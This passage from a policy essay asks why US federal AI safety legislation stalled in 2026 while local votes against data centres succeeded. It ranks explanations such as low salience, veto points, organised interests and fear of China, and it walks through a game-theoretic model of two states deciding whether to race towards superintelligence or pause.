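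Low salience also helps to explain the local results. A ballot measure lets residents vote on data centres separately, without weighing them against taxes, abortion or party loyalty. The economists Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate call this "unbundling". On the same ballot, a resident can vote to ban a data centre and vote for a member of Congress who opposes every AI bill.

Low salience does not easily explain the autumn of 2026, when AI was all over the news and Congress still did nothing, though a few weeks is a short test. It also doesn't explain why members of Congress chose not to act, only why they could. If politicians risk little by ignoring a majority, they should also risk little by pleasing it, and Illinois legislators passed their audit law almost unanimously.

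### An organised industry and a scattered public

The economist Mancur Olson offered one such reason in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $2 billion each and bring 340 million Americans benefits worth $60 each. The benefits, about $20 billion, are twice the costs. But each company will gladly spend millions to stop the rule. Hardly anyone will give up a weekend for $60, especially since people who stay at home receive the same benefit, so the companies organise and the public doesn't, even though the public has more at stake in total.

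The political scientist Pepper Culpepper also considered salience, the attention voters pay to an issue, in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulated hostile takeovers. Company managers usually got the rules they wanted because the subject was technical and voters ignored it. Politicians relied on the managers' expertise and often left the drafting to working groups that business dominated. On executive pay, by contrast, public anger gave politicians a reason to listen to voters, and expertise counted for less.

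The late cuts to California's SB 53 look like quiet politics. One of them narrowed the definition of "critical safety incident", a technical change unlikely to draw public protest. New York's governor weakened the RAISE Act after both chambers had passed it, when most people following the bill would have thought it settled.

This explanation works less well in Washington, because the industry was divided. Groups that wanted tighter rules outspent their opponents in the 2026 elections with help from Anthropic, and several chief executives had asked for a slowdown. Money also has less influence than Olson's argument might suggest. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues studied 98 issues on which interest groups had lobbied in Washington and found only a modest tendency for the better-resourced side to win. Organised interests probably explain why the state laws stop at disclosure and audits, which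 the largest developers can accept. They explain the lack of a federal disclosure law less well, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both supported some rules of that kind.

Olson's argument implies that opponents of AI infrastructure have the advantage in local disputes. A few hundred households near a proposed site each stand to lose a lot from noise, higher bills or lower property values, and they can all attend the same meeting. The people who would gain from the computing power are scattered across the world and don't know that the site exists. A developer has money at stake, but it can often respond to local opposition by building elsewhere, while it would have to fight a national law or obey it.

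### Veto points and the president

A veto point is a stage at which somebody can stop a proposal. A federal bill normally needs a committee's approval, a majority in the House, 60 votes to end debate in the Senate and the president's signature, and opponents can stop it by winning at any one of these stages.

In September 2026, opponents of AI regulation could have blocked a bill at almost any stage. Trump called the danger from AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail it needed was a strong and smart president. Roll Call reports that John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, did not see a solution that was "going to have a vote". Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee responsible, was unsure whether the two parties could agree. Republican senators held their weekly policy lunch during the uproar over Jacob Coxon's resignation, and several said afterwards that they had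 not discussed AI regulation in depth.

The Democrats' victories in November removed some of these obstacles, but Trump can still veto bills. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, and the new majorities are smaller than that. Sponsors who want a law before 2029 therefore have to write one he might sign, which can weaken a bill even if he never vetoes it. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes this situation as a chance to pass light-touch rules.

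In local decisions, the developer has to win at every stage, because a data centre needs several permissions and one refusal can stop it. Veto points also protected the states from Congress in 2025, when supporters of a ban on state AI laws controlled the House and had the president's backing but could not get the ban through the Senate.

Veto points matter most when someone powerful wants to use them to block a law, and their number alone explains outcomes in other countries poorly. Britain's Labour government has a majority in the House of Commons and faces few veto points, yet it has not passed the binding rules it promised. The European Union passed the broadest AI law in the West, even though it needed agreement among the Commission, the Parliament and a large majority of member states.

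### Losing the lead to China

House Speaker Mike Johnson said he opposed a moratorium "because then we will lose our edge to China". James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, made the same case against the Statement on Superintelligence. He pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, the month before the statement appeared.

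This argument describes a prisoner's dilemma. America gains by racing if China pauses, and must race to avoid falling behind if China doesn't. China's leaders reason the same way, so both countries race, even if both would prefer that neither did.

The argument about competition with China is a serious obstacle to a pause, and politicians in both parties make it. It is much weaker against audits, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, which would slow a company only slightly, but Congress has not passed those either. Americans put competition with China near the bottom of their goals for AI policy. Some politicians may be using China to justify a position they hold for other reasons. Texas's Republican governor, for example, stopped approving grid connections for data centres in August 2026, although computing capacity matters a great deal in a race with China.

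Fear of China had little influence on local votes, perhaps because residents of Sunbury, Ohio, don't expect a 25-megawatt cap there to determine who builds superintelligence. If hundreds of towns reason this way, their combined refusals could impose a burden that a national legislature would have rejected.

### When a moratorium would serve both countries

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) challenges the claim that racing is always in a state's interest. It models two states that each choose once between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

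In the model, if there is no catastrophe, the winning state gets a payoff of 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so at *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing. If the winner raced, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control of its system, a catastrophe that does damage *C* to both states. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but pausing removes the risk of catastrophe if that state wins anyway.

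If two equally capable states both pause, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, each has a 50 per cent chance of a safe win. With a safe win valued at *W* = 1, that chance is worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, the racer's chance of winning rises to 82 per cent and its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), where *C* is how bad losing control would be. That is more than 0.5 only when *C* is below about 1.6, so neither state gains by breaking a mutual pause if leaders think losing control would be more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good.

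The general condition is

*C* ≥ [*W* ÷ (1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1

Here *s* is the chance that a racing winner keeps control (0.85), and *P* is the state's chance of winning when both make the same choice. *B* measures how much racing helps and equals (1 − *s*) ÷ *σ*, where *σ* is the uncertainty about the technology. A similar formula gives the cost at which a state would pause even against a racing rival. The two formulas give these thresholds.

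| Situation | Mutual pause is stable once *C* reaches | Mutual race stops being stable once *C* reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The same, but more uncertainty (*σ* = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| The same as the first row, but a smaller prize (*W* = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| The same as the first row, but one state leads (73 per cent likely to win) | 2.8 | 4.3 |

In the first row, when *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable. Each state will pause if it trusts the other to pause, and race if it doesn't. Roussel and colleagues call this range Trust. They call the range below 1.6 Preemption, where both states race, and the range above 8.9 Safe Harmony, where both pause whatever they expect of each other. Anyone who thinks superintelligence might kill everybody would put *C* far above 1.6. On that view, the obstacle to a mutual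 pause is a lack of trust rather than the conflict of interests that the China argument assumes.

A fourth world, Subversion, appears when one state is well ahead. The leading state pauses because it will probably win anyway, but the laggard races because cutting corners is its best chance. This is close to what Johnson fears. The laggard is therefore harder to persuade, so if China is behind, a stable pause requires more fear of losing control from China's leaders than from America's.

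The model makes a pause look more attractive than a real one might be. A pausing state keeps its chance of building superintelligence and bears no risk if it succeeds, so the "moratorium" is a slower but safe route to superintelligence, which an open-ended prohibition would not offer. The model also leaves out how either state could verify that the other had stopped. The 15 per cent risk is a judgement drawn from surveys in which experts disagreed widely.

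Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications. In their model, both states know who is ahead and agree on *C*, neither can change course later, and the race ends with the first winner. They expect that adding more countries would make a moratorium harder to sustain. They also treat each country as a single rational actor, although a president who faces an election every four years may want something different from what is best for the country over twenty years.

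Leaders act on their own estimate of *C*, the damage from losing control. Roussel and colleagues argue that this estimate is rising, and cite the open letters of 2023, the summit at Bletchley Park and the safety institutes that governments set up afterwards. Four months after their paper appeared, however, the American president called the danger a hoax. A leader who puts *C* near zero will race, whatever its true value. The model therefore implies that campaigners can help by raising leaders' estimates of *C*, but they would have to do so in Beijing as well as in Washington.

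### Disagreement over what to demand

Even when a majority wants something done about AI, there may be no majority for any particular bill. In a hypothetical legislature of 100 members, 60 want a federal law. Of those, 25 want disclosure rules that override state laws, 20 want audits that leave state laws alone, and 15 want a pause. If each group votes against the others' bills, no proposal gets more than 25 votes.

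Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of bills in Congress to regulate the AI industry or help it grow. Sponsors disagreed about who should be in charge. Lori Trahan wanted the Commerce Department to oversee safety, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to run tests, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran wanted to let Homeland Security order shutdowns, and Bernie Sanders wanted a new department. When Trahan and Jay Obernolte published their draft in June, a safety group complained that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call.

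The disagreement most likely to block a bill is over preemption, which means federal law overriding state laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak, and some safety advocates dislike it too. Most Republicans working on the issue, and many companies, want preemption in return for accepting any rules at all.

The groups could probably compromise on other questions. Most people who march for a pause would accept compulsory audits as a start. In Illinois, nearly every legislator agreed on a moderate bill. A united movement would still have faced Trump's veto, so disagreement among the groups probably delayed federal law more than it prevented it.

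Opponents of a data centre can block it even if they have different reasons for opposing it. One neighbour may hate the noise, another may fear for her job, and a third may worry about extinction, but all three vote against it. A coalition that has to write a law must also agree on what should happen instead.

### Whether three years is slow

Some observers would say there is little to explain because so little time has passed. The first widely reported call for a pause came in March 2023, and by the end of 2026 three American states had passed frontier safety laws. The ozone treaty came 13 years after the first scientific warning. *Gay Rights in Congress* (Krimmel, Lax and Phillips, 2016) examined 23 congressional votes between 1993 and 2010 and concluded that Congress had responded only to a limited extent to majorities that had supported several gay rights policies for some time. Even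 the four years that Gilens and Page allowed for a policy to pass have not elapsed since the March 2023 call.

Tobacco is a closer comparison, because a rich industry was selling a popular product. The US Surgeon General reported in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer. Congress required warning labels the next year but did not let the Food and Drug Administration regulate cigarettes until 2009. If AI follows that path, the disclosure laws of 2025 and 2026 correspond to the warning labels, and stronger controls could be decades away.

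Legislators can move much faster. Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, an attack on dangerous cars, in November 1965, and the United States had a national car safety law by September 1966. Congress may be nearing a similar point with AI. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported in September 2026 that lawmakers were becoming more willing to regulate AI, though the process might not be quick.

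The historical comparison is fair to legislators, and it is a reason to hesitate before calling the movement a failure. It is less reassuring to people who think the danger is close. Many people died while tobacco legislation was delayed, but Congress could still pass it 45 years later. If Dario Amodei is right that AI agents could take over much of the internet within months, a legislature could move at the usual historical pace and still be too late.

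### Whether legislators are right to discount the polls

A legislator might also say that the polls deserve little weight, because people give up nothing by telling a pollster that AI should slow down. A real pause could delay medical treatments, shrink pensions invested in technology shares, and eliminate jobs in places that build data centres. Voters who demanded the pause might then punish the politicians who delivered it. The political scientist V. O. Key called these later judgements "latent" opinion, and a sensible politician tries to anticipate them.

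Polls on AI restraint rarely mention what respondents would have to give up, and support falls when a question also presents innovation as a reasonable goal or asks about a ban instead of regulation. Such polls don't give a legislator enough evidence to conclude that voters want all frontier training stopped.

But in local votes in Ohio, Wisconsin and elsewhere, people turned away data centre investment worth billions of dollars after officials and developers told them about the tax revenue they would lose. These votes make it harder to argue that concern disappears as soon as people hear what restriction would cost, though they don't prove that people would accept slower medical research.

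The argument from shallow preferences is a reason to be careful about a moratorium, whose downsides could be large and hard to predict, but a poor reason to reject annual audits, which ordinary people would barely notice. If legislators doubt that the public has thought about the downsides, they could find out what people support once they have, for example by giving a citizens' assembly the evidence and several weeks to debate it.

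### How the explanations rank

| Rank | Explanation | Fit with the federal stalemate | Fit with the local successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low salience | Good: few members risk their seats over AI | Good: a ballot measure asks about data centres alone |
| 2 | Veto points and the president | Good, but poor for Britain | Good: one board or referendum can stop a site |
| 3 | Organised interests | Partial: the industry is divided | Good: the neighbours are the organised side |
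| 4 | Disagreement over demands | Partial: it delays bills that Trump might veto anyway | Good: people with different motives can all vote no |
| 5 | Fear of China | Good for a pause, poor for audits | Weak: towns mostly ignore the argument |

The order of the top two reasons is debatable. Trump's opposition was the immediate obstacle in 2026, and a president who wanted a disclosure law could probably have had one. Low salience comes first because it explains why he and Republican leaders could oppose something so popular at little apparent risk, and because it also fits Britain, where no comparable veto exists. The two reasons are linked, since a president who expected to lose several points in every swing state over AI would have a strong reason to sign a bill.

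Organised interests rank third because they explain what the state laws contain better than they explain why there is no federal law. Disagreement among the campaigns ranks lower still because they could resolve most of it by compromising, but would still need the president's signature.

Fear of China would rank higher, either first or second, if the question were only why no country has adopted a pause. Higher priority among voters, a friendlier president and a united movement might be enough to get an American audit law, but a president who believed that China would race ahead could still refuse to pause AI development.
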